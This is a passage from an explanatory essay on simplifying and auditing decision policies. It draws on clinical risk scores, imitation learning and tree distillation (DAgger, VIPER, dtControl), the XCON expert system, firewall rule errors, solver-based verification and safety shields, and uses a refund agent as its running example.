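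The later result is less certain, because 68% of patients in 2017–2018 began taking anticoagulants within the year and left the analysis, compared with 20% at the start. Those who remained untreated may have been unusual. But *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* (Lam, Bucci and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two scores predicted strokes about equally well in 21,260 patients from an international registry.

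This cut affects women near the threshold. In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, Boettger, Sedighi and colleagues (2025) studied 161 patients with atrial fibrillation who had just had a stroke or a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. Without the point for sex, 11 of the 81 women scored 1 or less, compared with one of the 80 men. Boettger and colleagues worry that such women will now miss treatment. Their study can't show how often that would do harm, because it included only people who had already had one of these events.

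The previous European guideline had also set its thresholds one point higher for women than for men. Doctors who followed it exactly will make the same decisions under the new score, but with one fewer variable and one fewer set of thresholds to remember. Only doctors who had been using the same threshold for both sexes will treat fewer women. The number of women affected also depends on their ages. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* reports that only 3.2% of women in a Spanish group with an average age of 80 fell below 2 points, as expected, since everyone aged 75 or over gets 2 points for age alone.

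### What rounding costs

These comparisons mix the cost of dropping variables with the cost of simplifying the weights. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, measured the second cost separately. Their method, select-regress-and-round, turns a dataset into a points score in three steps:

1. Select up to k features by adding them one at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step.
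2. Fit a regression to those features alone, which gives each one a weight β.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is M, and round each to the nearest whole number.

In symbols, feature j gets w_j = round(M × β_j / max|β_i|) points. For example, if M is 3 and the weights are 1.9, 0.8 and −0.3, the points are 3, 1 and 0. The third feature drops out of the score, so rounding can shorten a rule as well as simplify it.

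Jung and colleagues tried the method on 22 public datasets, on tasks such as telling malignant cells from benign ones. They built scores with one to ten features and values of M from 1 to 3. With M set at 3, the average AUC was within one percentage point of the unrounded regression's at every number of features. Searching for the best whole-number weights, for up to six hours per model, produced scores that were no more accurate.

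Dropping features and combining them by simple addition reduced performance more than rounding did. Scores with at most five features had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as a regression on all the features (38 on average). A random forest on all the features reached 92%. Rounding reduces performance only slightly, which is a good reason to use whole-number points, but this doesn't show that five features are enough.

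Jung and colleagues explain the results by treating simplification as random noise added to an accurate score. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution,

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. When the full model has an AUC of 0.90 and γ is 0.1, the simple rule has an AUC of 0.89. When γ is 1, it has 0.82, a loss that many users would not consider small.

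The assumption of random noise is reasonable for rounding but can be badly wrong for a deleted condition. Removing altered mental status from PESI lowers every confused patient's score and no one else's. If confused patients are rare, the AUC will hardly change, however much the short rule underestimates their risk.

### Whether rules beat judgement

A more basic objection, argued by the emergency physician Morgenstern, is that many clinical rules are no better than a doctor's judgement, so shortening them only makes a poor tool more convenient. Morgenstern cites a review of decision aids published in one leading journal, in which only 11% of the studies compared the aid with physicians' judgement. Physicians did better in 29% of those comparisons and the aid in 10%. Another review covered 31 studies of 25 rules and found none that beat judgement on both sensitivity and specificity (the share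 of people without the condition whom a test correctly clears).

| Rule and patients | Rule: sensitivity, specificity | Physicians: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules, adults | 89%, 26% | 82%, 68% |
| Ottawa ankle rules, 80 children | 100%, 30% | 64%, 76% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 100%, 44% | 92%, 54% |

In each row the rule caught more injuries but also sent more uninjured people for imaging. Physicians could make the same trade-off by ordering an X-ray whenever they had the slightest doubt. In the study of adults, the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, and the rules would have sent 76% of patients for X-rays, twice as many as the physicians did. But those physicians had first filled in a form listing every finding in the rules, so the result supports judgement after using a checklist more than it supports unaided judgement.

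The bail decisions studied by Jung and colleagues cast doubt on another of Morgenstern's arguments, that a rule can hardly outperform the experts who supplied its candidate findings because it keeps only some of what they consider. Their rule for releasing defendants before trial uses only age and the number of court dates missed. A 22-year-old who has missed one date scores 12, above the limit of 10.5, and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old who has missed two scores 10 and is released without bail.

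Judges in the 165,000 cases released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would have released 84%, with 13.6% missing a date. The rule performed almost as well as a random forest with 64 features. The judges had more information than the rule used, but they applied it inconsistently, with some releasing over 90% of defendants and others about half.

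The 13.6% figure is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Jung and colleagues tested how much a factor known only to the judges could change the estimates. Even a strong factor typically changed them by only about one percentage point.

Other replies to the objection come from medicine. As Morgenstern acknowledges, physicians who trained after a rule became standard have absorbed it, so comparing their judgment with the rule partly tests the rule against itself. Rules can also bring beginners closer to an expert's level. Some rules have improved care in controlled trials, including the neck rule in the table, which reduced imaging.

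The objection is therefore strong only against rules that nobody has compared with the alternative. A firm that shrinks an AI policy should compare the short policy with whatever it replaces, which may be the longer policy, a neural network or the staff who used to decide.

### Which steps carry over to AI policies

A shop that wants a shorter refund policy has to define the outcome, as medicine does, by stating which refunds it would regret. It needs to check agreement between employees only for conditions that require judgment. Two employees will agree on whether an amount is over 500, but perhaps not on whether half an order counts as a returned item. The shop can have both label the same hundred requests, calculate kappa (a measure of their agreement), and rewrite or drop the condition if kappa is low.

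Selection and rounding are easier for an AI policy than for a clinical rule. Medical researchers had to wait 30 days to learn who had died, but the software comparison described earlier can immediately list every difference between a long policy and a short one. This list is equivalent to Vinson and colleagues' count of who moved, and it is more informative than an average.

For example, the refund agent's policy shrinks from six rules to three if the shop deletes rules 3, 4 and 5. The agent then refers flagged accounts, refuses large refunds for items the customer has kept, and refunds everything else. Account age and earlier refunds no longer matter, and the decision stays the same in 29 of the 32 situations. In the other three, a customer with a new account and an earlier refund now gets the money without a staff check. If such requests make up 1% of the total, the short policy agrees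 with the long one 99% of the time but still refunds every one of these requests. Agreement with the long policy doesn't show that either policy is right, so the shop still needs to look at outcomes.

When a rule is shortened, the threshold determines who is worse off. The short PESI sends more people to hospital because its makers set the limit at zero. A payment policy shortened with a similarly cautious threshold would hold more honest payments, while a less cautious one would release more fraudulent payments. The firm should record which it chose and why, because the rules alone won't show this.

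Validation also applies to AI policies, and the stroke score is a reason to repeat it. A condition that was useful ten years ago may no longer be, and one that researchers dropped as useless may start to matter. Fraudsters adapt faster than stroke risks change, so a payment policy probably needs retesting more often than a clinical score.

Impact studies carry over least well, because clinicians can overrule a rule before it affects the patient. A doctor who sees that a woman with a clot in her lungs is confused will not send her home just because she scores 0. An agent that runs the short rule would discharge her and everyone like her. When a firm shortens a policy that runs without supervision, it should therefore list the rare and serious conditions that statistical selection tends to remove, and put them back by hand even if they don't change average performance. Medicine's methods for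 deriving rules also offer little help with a policy whose actions change the situations it has to handle next.

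## What an AI policy loses when it is made smaller

The three-rule refund policy from the previous section drops the staff check for new accounts with an earlier refund, which made up 1% of requests in the example. But that 1% comes from when the six-rule policy was running. Under the six rules, a thief who opened an account and kept the goods could collect one refund of up to 500, and the agent referred the next request to staff. Under the three rules, the agent also grants the second and third requests, so such requests will become more common.

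### How errors build up

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how many mistakes a program makes on average when it imitates an expert. If the program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. This limit is higher than Tε because the program's first mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end.

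With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, independent mistakes would average 0.1 per run. If the first mistake spoiled every later step, the average would be about 5, compared with a theoretical limit of 10.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no imitation method avoids this growth, even one that can consult the expert during training. Many real tasks are easier than the worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the damage need only grow in proportion to T if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the system can recover from a wrong action, as well as how often it takes one.

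### Copying a network into a tree

Engineers usually obtain a small tree for such tasks by distillation, which trains the tree to copy a neural network, called the expert. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which records what the expert does and trains the copy on those examples. Ross and colleagues tried it on a kart-racing game, with a human driver as the expert and a simple linear formula as the copy. Extra laps from the driver didn't reduce how often the copy fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the copy got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them.

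Their alternative, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples from the situations the copy gets itself into:

1. Run the expert, record its actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the record.
4. Train a new copy on the whole record, then repeat from step 2.
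5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off.

DAgger in its basic form counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so a tree can use many nodes on decisions that hardly matter. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each situation s a weight:

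w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward to come if the network acts from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the reward to come if the system takes action a first and the network acts after that, and the minimum is over all possible actions. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action. In balancing a pole, a push in the wrong direction loses little when the pole is upright but loses the game when it is about to fall. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to their weights, so the tree fits more closely in situations where the worst action loses more reward.

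Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which agreement with the expert is a very bad guide to performance. One policy differs from the expert in a single situation and earns no reward, while another agrees with the expert in only one situation and earns almost the full reward. The 78.3% agreement of the power-grid tree described earlier is therefore not enough to judge how well the tree would run the grid.

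In the video game Pong, VIPER's trees needed far fewer nodes than DAgger's to reach the same score. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is a perfect win.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

With VIPER, gaining the last point made the tree six times as large. A firm could reasonably give up that point to get a tree of 127 nodes, though even this is about four times the starting limit suggested earlier for working out a decision. The trees also tested positions and speeds, not the raw image, so an auditor who read one would still have to trust the software that extracted those numbers from the screen.

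The tree size needed varied greatly between tasks. A tree with one test was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, while the tree for a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% less than the robot's network. Some of these trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance.

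### Which tasks allow a small policy

Kohler and colleagues, who measured policies by running time and program size, also tested how well small policies perform. They distilled networks into about 40,000 policies of 15 kinds, including trees of 4 to 128 nodes, weighted sums and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for four Atari games.

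On the simple tasks, the small policies almost always matched the original networks. On the robot tasks and games, they fell short on average, but some did well. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which describes each situation with 20 variables, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The number of variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. In a statistical model of the results, it accounted for 81% of the predictive weight for running time and 36% for program size.

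The researchers counted an Atari game as solved if a policy reached the lower of the network's score and a human's, which was 14 points for Pong, so a solved game did not require a perfect score. They tried few policies on each game and no tree with more than 128 nodes, so the failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no readable policy exists for that game.

Making a policy smaller doesn't always make it worse. In Pong, only policies below a certain complexity solved the game, perhaps because a simple policy is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A tree gave the best trade-off between readability and performance in Pong, but a small neural network did in a moon-landing task. A firm that insists on a tree may therefore lose more performance than it needs to.

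### Training a small tree directly

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree distilled from a network will perform poorly if no tree can imitate that network well, even though a different tree might still do the task well. The paper therefore proposes training the tree on the task's rewards instead of on a network's decisions.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) tested this idea on a four-cell grid with a reward in the bottom right. A tree with one test is enough, moving the agent right if it is in the left column and down otherwise.

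In this method, the learner can either make a move or check something about its position, such as whether it is in the left column. Each check becomes a test in the tree. The learner has to decide from the results alone, because with direct access to its position it would not need the checks. Before the first check, it cannot distinguish the four cells, although the right move differs between them, so updating its estimate of a move in one cell also changes the estimate for the other three.

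Across many settings, a standard learning algorithm found the one-test tree in only 3% of runs. When it was given its position, it solved the same grid in 50% of runs. In another experiment, the algorithms most often produced a tree with no tests, which repeated one move.

The same approach worked consistently on a sorting task in which no answer affected the next case. This suggests that the difficulty comes from combining limited information with sequential decisions. Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation instead, or trees whose shape the designer fixes in advance.

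They also found that imitating an expert can fail to find the best small tree. Every move is equally good in the goal cell. If the expert happens to go left there, it uses three different moves across the grid, but a tree with one test can produce only two. VIPER almost always found the right tree when the expert chose at random between equally good moves, but did worse when the expert always picked the first on its list. Some of a large policy's size can therefore come from choices that don't affect how well it performs.

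### A robot controller cut from 33 nodes to five

A tool published in July 2026 removes many such choices. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a robot that has to reach a repair site on a hillside grid without hitting an obstacle. The robot can move in four directions, but each time it moves there is a 10% chance that it slides south instead.

The tool's predecessor needed 33 nodes to write out the best controller. The new tool cut this to 21 with no loss by leaving out positions the robot never reaches and making similar savings. When Kinská and colleagues let the chance of success drop by up to 0.001, the tool produced a tree of five nodes, with two tests and three actions. Under this tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and then down.

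The tool needs a complete model of the task, with the probability of every outcome. It then works in four steps:

1. Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, finds the best possible chance of success. Where several actions are equally good, the tool tries to keep more than one, so that the tree has more freedom.
2. The tool drops situations where the choice hardly matters, including any from which the best and worst possible play differ by less than the permitted loss.
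3. It learns a tree from the remaining situations and cuts branches that contribute little.
4. Storm calculates the chance of success with the finished tree. If the loss is too large, the tool takes fewer shortcuts and builds the tree again.

The result satisfies

|V_tree(s₀) − V_best(s₀)| ≤ ε,

where s₀ is the starting situation, V is the chance of success from there, and ε is the permitted loss. This is stronger than a good score on test runs, because Storm's calculation takes in every course of events in the model.

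Kinská and colleagues tried the tool on 38 benchmark problems and kept the smallest tree from 12 configurations. They consider a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, though they didn't test this on readers.

| Permitted loss | Trees with at most 15 nodes, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

Almost all of the improvement came from allowing a loss of one in a million. Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because numerical problems stopped the tool from handling some benchmarks when it allowed no loss.

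With a permitted loss of 0.01, 18 of the trees had just one node. The largest reduction was for a protocol that lets five processes share a resource. Its controller had 171,373 nodes with the older tool and one node with the new tool, because success was certain whatever the controller chose. A huge policy can therefore come from an easy task, and a firm should look for choices that don't affect the outcome before concluding that its policy is too complex to read.

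Even a tree with one node can leave an auditor unsure what the system will do. When the tree's action isn't available, the system picks at random from the actions that are. An auditor would need the model to find out when this happens, and even then could only give the probability of each action.

### Rare situations behind a good average

A permitted loss of 0.001 means the tree may fail every time in some situations, as long as they arise in fewer than one run in 1,000. The five-node robot tree uses some of this allowance because the robot goes up before it goes right, which risks sliding repeatedly and hitting an obstacle.

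How much this matters depends on the scale of use and on how good the original policy was. At 10,000 runs a day, a loss of 0.001 means up to ten more daily failures. If the best controller failed once in 10,000 runs, the smaller one could fail 11 times as often and still meet the guarantee. For a controller that already fails once in 100 runs, the same loss would add at most a tenth to the number of failures. A firm should therefore compare the permitted loss with the current failure rate.

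Audits are often meant to find rare, serious failures, which a single average can hide. If success means finishing a delivery on time, arriving late and running someone over each count as one failure. The firm can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit on the chance of each serious harm, such as hitting a person, and checking the finished tree against each limit.

The guarantee also covers only runs that begin at the starting situation and follow the model's probabilities. The tool may have ignored positions that the robot should never reach, so nobody knows how the tree will perform if someone puts the robot in one of them. If rain doubles the chance of sliding, Storm's calculation no longer applies.

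VIPER's weights don't help with rare situations either. They give more influence to situations where a mistake would do more harm, but a situation that never came up in the training runs has no examples to weight. Bastani and colleagues found such a gap in a 31-node tree that had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in testing. They used software to search for any possible way to lose, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. If the test had 50 runs, as it did for the original network, a perfect score would be consistent with a loss rate of up to about 6%.

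The tree's simple structure also helped the researchers repair it. They found the region where the tree chose a bad action, added one test at the top, and proved that the new tree never loses. A smaller policy can therefore have more faults than the original and still be safer to use, if someone finds and fixes the faults.

### The copy and the original network

The original Pong network didn't have the fault that Bastani and colleagues found in the tree, but they couldn't tell whether it had other faults. Their proof about the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network, which may choose different actions. An auditor who finds a fault in a copy can test the network in the same situation, but finding no fault in the copy doesn't prove that the network has none.

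Testing the original policy and the smaller one on the same situations can limit how often they might disagree, but it can't rule out disagreement. If they agree in all of 10,000 randomly chosen situations, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 300 different decisions per million. This limit applies only to situations like those in the sample, so the test provides little information about rare ones.

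Auditing a tree that copies a network therefore counts as auditing the system only if the firm runs the tree. If the tree performs much worse, the firm has a good reason to keep the network, because worse performance in a car or a hospital can injure people. But the audit of the tree doesn't cover the network, so the firm then needs a way to check the network itself.

### A gearbox table with 30 entries

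Car makers have a practical reason to run the copy. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* that the international standard for safety-related car software makes no provision for machine learning, so engineers still rely on lookup tables. The researchers, some of them at Bosch Engineering, trained neural networks to choose gears in an automatic car and then turned them into tables. They tested the results only in simulation, with the kind of vehicle model that engineers use in development.

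The networks chose a gear from the car's speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Because there were only three variables, Laflamme and colleagues could cover the whole range evenly by sampling 100 values of each, which gave a million situations. They trained trees of limited depth on the networks' choices. To turn a tree into a table, they used all its thresholds to split each variable into ranges, then listed the gear for each combination of ranges. N thresholds split a variable into N + 1 ranges. The tree they examined most closely had a depth of three, with two thresholds for the car's speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so its table had 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

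The next table compares that tree with its network and with the simulation's standard gear-shift map on the driving test used for training. A fault means the car strayed too far from the required speed, and the test allows ten faults.

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth three | 40.88 | 0 |
| Standard map | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only 27% of the network's gain in miles per gallon over the standard map, but it had fewer speed faults than either the network or the map. Laflamme and colleagues chose this tree because it beat the standard map, so it was a favourable example. On driving tests not used in training, trees of depth three generally used more fuel than the networks and gave less consistent results. Trees of depth six did about as well as the networks, but a deeper tree would have needed a larger table.

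The 30 entries were few enough for an odd one to stand out. At speeds above about 40 km/h with light pressure on the pedal, the gears listed for rising engine speeds are 8, 8, 8, 8 and 5. Changing down when the engine is already turning fast makes little sense, but the tree changed down in the simulated drive while the network and the standard map stayed in gear 8. Laflamme and colleagues attribute the mistake to the tree's limited depth. They suggest an engineer could change the 5 to an 8 and check that the controller improves.

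Another fault is much harder to see in the table because no single entry is wrong. Both the network and the tree changed gear far more often than the standard map, which could make the car uncomfortable and wear out its parts. Training didn't penalise this. The frequent changes come from the car moving back and forth between entries, so an engineer could approve all 30 entries one by one and still miss the problem, although it is obvious in a graph of the gears over time.

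## Auditing a policy that is too large to read

Some policies stay too large to read even after engineers have removed everything they can. Companies have run rule sets of this size since the 1980s. The best-documented examples are company network firewalls and a system that configured computers.

### XCON and its 6,200 rules

XCON, originally named R1, was a program at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It read a customer's order for a computer, added any missing parts and worked out where about 90 components should go. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that it had about 750 if-then rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980, about 1,000 roughly a year later, and then 2,500. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give about 3,500 in *Expert Systems*, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) give 6,200 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. The last jump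 is so large that the 1986 figure may have been out of date when it was published.

Bobrow and colleagues also explain why 2,500 of the rules were added. Nearly half refined what XCON already did, about 35% handled new types of computer, and about 15% gave it new tasks such as planning cable layouts. XCON would therefore have kept growing, though more slowly, even if it had kept to its original task.

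About half of the rules also changed every year, according to Soloway and colleagues. For a set of 6,200, that is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. If an auditor had taken six months to read the whole set, about a quarter of the rules would have changed by the time they finished.

XCON nevertheless configured over 97% of the orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers, and Soloway and colleagues call its performance satisfactory, although it was becoming harder to change. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. The team divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Digital also developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. The maintainers worked on the rules for a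 living, so an outside auditor would probably have found the rules even harder to understand.

### Errors in firewall rules

A firewall decides which connections to let into or out of a network, and its policy is usually a list of rules. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 rule sets for firewalls made by Check Point. They had 144 rules on average, and the largest had 2,671. Wool checked each for 12 kinds of error, such as a rule that lets any type of traffic in, and measured complexity as

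RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2,

where objects are the named groups of addresses that the rules use, and i is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of connections that traffic can pass between. The number of errors was roughly ln(RC) + 1.5.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 Check Point and Cisco rule sets and 36 kinds of error. It used a new complexity measure, FC. For Check Point, FC was the number of rules times the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. For Cisco, it was the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. The number of errors was roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10.

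| Complexity | Predicted errors in 2004, out of 12 | Predicted errors in 2010, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10.7 | 22 |

The two complexity measures differ, but in both studies a rule set ten times as complex had about a fifth more of the possible kinds of error.

The samples weren't random, because the rule sets came from organisations that were paying to have them audited. Wool also co-founded AlgoSec, which sells firewall analysis software. A more basic problem is that both studies counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it. A longer list is more likely to contain each kind at least once, even if administrators write every rule with the same care. The studies therefore don't show that administrators understood long lists less well, although a single bad rule can be enough to let an attacker in.

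Small rule sets weren't always safe either. In the first study, every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two other firewalls below 100 had at least six errors. Some errors came from outside the written rules, so an auditor who read only those rules would have missed them. Check Point's settings included checkboxes that created broad rules, and older versions had several switched on by default.

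### Splitting the policy into modules

If every pair of XCON's 6,200 rules could interact, there would be about 19 million pairs to compare. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. There are far fewer pairs to compare if a policy is split into modules that don't interact. A policy with 60 rules has 1,770 pairs, but splitting it into six such modules of ten rules leaves only 270.

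A good split can also make faults easier to see. Suppose the shop splits the refund agent's policy by whether the customer has returned the item. For returned items, rule 4 becomes "otherwise, refund", so rule 5 below it never applies. For items the customer has kept, rule 2 already refuses every request over 500 that gets past rule 1, so none are left for rule 5 to refer. An auditor had to combine rules 2 and 4 to see why rule 5 was dead in the original list, but in each module they only have to compare it with one other rule.

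Modules can still affect each other if one changes a fact that another reads. When the returned-items module pays a refund, "earlier refund" becomes true for that customer's next request, which may go to the other module. XCON's rules were linked in a similar way. A typical rule applied at only one stage of the work, such as fitting parts into a box, but its action could move the system to another stage. The description of each module should therefore list the facts the module reads, the actions it can take and the facts it changes.

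Wool recommends installing a separate firewall for a new part of a network instead of adding rules to the main one. The formula in the second study supports this less than it seems to, because splitting a firewall can raise the total number of predicted errors. A Check Point firewall with 200 rules, six connections and 800 objects has a complexity of 2,000 and about 16 predicted errors. Two firewalls, each with half of everything, have a complexity of 700 and about 13 predicted errors each, or 26 in total. The case for splitting is that each error may expose only part of the network, and that each list is easier to check. But *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity* offers only a hypothesis, for user studies to test, that people find less modular firewall policies more complex.

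### Naming shared concepts

Named concepts slowed readers down in experiments by Lage and colleagues, but each name appeared only twice. In a large policy, many rules can share one definition. If 40 rules mention a "risky account", the shop can change the account-age limit from 30 days to 60 in one place, and the auditor can check one definition instead of 40 copies.

AT&T used this approach in PROSE, a system for configuring telephone equipment. PROSE built its concepts from simpler ones and automatically checked them for contradictions. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack shared, so a rule limited the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. Wright and colleagues report that product experts could easily understand the definitions with a little help, and often corrected mistakes when reviewing them with the developers. This was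 the developers' impression, and they didn't test readers' understanding.

A name can also mislead people who don't check its definition. Firewall administrators usually assume that a named group of addresses lies either inside or outside the network. In Wool's first study, one of the two most common errors was a group that included both. Any rule that uses such a group to cover outsiders may then apply to insiders too. An auditor should therefore test a concept's definition on borderline cases before reading the rules that use it.

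### Sampling cases by risk

An auditor who can't read every rule can still check the policy's decisions on a sample of cases, and take more cases from groups where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose 1% of refund requests come from new accounts with an earlier refund, and a refund policy gets 2% of those wrong. A random sample of 500 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. If the auditor takes 250 of the 500 from that group, the chance is over 99%. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all requests.

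The sample should include cases decided by each rule. A log of which rule made each decision makes these cases easy to find, and would show that rule 5 of the refund agent has never decided anything. But a rule missing from the log may apply to a situation that hasn't come up yet, so the log alone can't prove that the rule can never decide a case.

Complaints are another source of cases. Digital sorted reported problems with XCON into incorrect configuration knowledge, missing knowledge, wrong descriptions of parts in the database, mistakes in the input, and confusion by the person who reported the problem. An auditor who read only the rules could not have found the wrong descriptions or the mistakes in the input.

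Sampling by risk works only as well as the auditor's idea of where the risks are. Auditors won't take extra cases from a group they don't suspect, and even a large sample can miss a narrow exception.

### Asking a solver about the refund agent

Formal verification can check a policy in every situation at once. An auditor describes something that should never happen, and a program called a solver either finds a situation where it happens or proves that none exists.

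For example, the auditor can ask whether the refund agent ever refunds more than 500 without a referral. Let L mean that the amount is over 500, F that there is a fraud flag, R that the customer has returned the item, N that the account is new, and E that there was an earlier refund. Rule 6 never pays more than 500, so only rule 4 could make such a refund. It does so when

L and not F and R and not (N and E).

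The solver finds that these conditions can all be true together and gives an example. Three of the 32 possible situations fit. In two of them, the customer has had no earlier refund and the shop is willing to pay, so the question was too broad. Adding "and E" leaves one situation, an older account with an earlier refund, which rule 5 should have caught. If the shop moves rule 5 above rule 4 and repeats the narrower question, the solver proves that no such situation remains.

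The auditor can also ask whether any request can reach rule 5 and meet its conditions. It would have to get past rules 1 to 4 and then satisfy rule 5:

not F and not (L and not R) and not (N and E) and not R and (L and E).

The end of this formula requires a large refund for an item the customer has kept, but "not (L and not R)" forbids exactly that. The solver finds the contradiction and reports that rule 5 is dead. It doesn't check situations one by one, so it can often handle policies with too many situations to list.

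Solvers work best when the rules are simple. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a trade-off between how easily a logic can be automated and how much it can express. PROSE's language, for example, had no general "or" and no "not", partly to keep its automatic checks manageable. Policies made of yes-or-no conditions and fixed thresholds are simple enough for standard solvers.

### Which questions are easy for a computer

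*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is for a computer to answer four questions about different models that take yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "hard" means that no known method is fast on every large model.

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
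| How few facts would have to change to change the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If these facts are fixed, how many situations lead to the decision? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

An auditor can use a computer to find out what a decision tree never does in a given situation. The computer ignores the branches that contradict the stated facts and looks at the end points that are left. In the refund tree, if the amount is over 500 and the customer has kept the item, the only end points left are "refer" and "refuse", so the agent never pays. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so a computer could quickly check even a tree with 100,000 nodes, which nobody could read.

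A computer can easily find a set of facts that guarantees a decision tree's decision and from which no fact can be removed. Such a set is often good enough to explain the decision, although the smallest one is hard to find. Counting the combinations that give a particular weighted sum is hard mainly when the weights are large. For a points score with small whole numbers, a computer can easily count how many combinations give each total.

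Some questions about a decision set are easy for a computer to answer too. It can check each refund rule separately to see whether any allows a refund over 500, and it can check pairs of rules to find conflicts. But to find out whether the set leaves any case uncovered, it has to consider all the rules together, and no known method does this quickly for every set. For decision lists, all nine questions that Audemard and colleagues studied were hard.

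These results describe worst cases, and solvers are often fast on real policies. Kohler and colleagues point out that engineers verify trees and neural networks with very different software, so measured speeds aren't a reliable way to compare the two either.

### When a valid proof isn't enough

The proofs about the refund agent so far cover one decision at a time. To prove something about a series of decisions, the solver also needs a model of the environment, which describes how each action affects the next situation. The proof about the repaired Pong tree and the guarantees from dtControl 2+ε both rely on such a model.

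Suppose the shop wants to prove that a customer who keeps the goods can't collect more than 500 in total from an account under 30 days old without a staff check. This is true if the shop records each refund before the next request arrives, because the first refund can't exceed 500 and rule 3 refers every later request to staff. But if the records update overnight, a thief can make five requests in one day and the agent will pay all five. The proof would still be valid, but it would wrongly assume that the shop records refunds immediately.

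The property also doesn't cover day 31 onward, when rule 3 no longer applies and a customer with no fraud flag can keep the goods and collect up to 500 again and again. It doesn't limit the number of accounts a thief can open either. The solver also assumes the system's records are correct, so if the warehouse logs an empty box as a returned item, the agent may refund 800 for it without breaking any rule. Someone who knows the business has to look for such gaps, because the solver checks only the properties it is given.

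### Putting a readable shield around the policy

A firm can also put a small, checked policy, called a safety shield, between a large policy and the outside world. The shield replaces any action that could cause a stated harm with a safe one. For the refund agent, a shield could turn every refund over 500 into a referral if the customer has had an earlier refund. To confirm that this harm can't happen, the auditor only has to understand the shield, even if the policy behind it has 10,000 rules or is a neural network.

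A shield for a robot has to account for the later consequences of each action, because by the time the robot starts to slide towards an obstacle it may be too late to stop. Engineers can use a model of the environment to compute which actions are safe in each situation, but the resulting table may be too large to read. Representing the table as a decision tree can make it readable. Each end point of the tree lists the actions the shield allows, and the main policy chooses among them.

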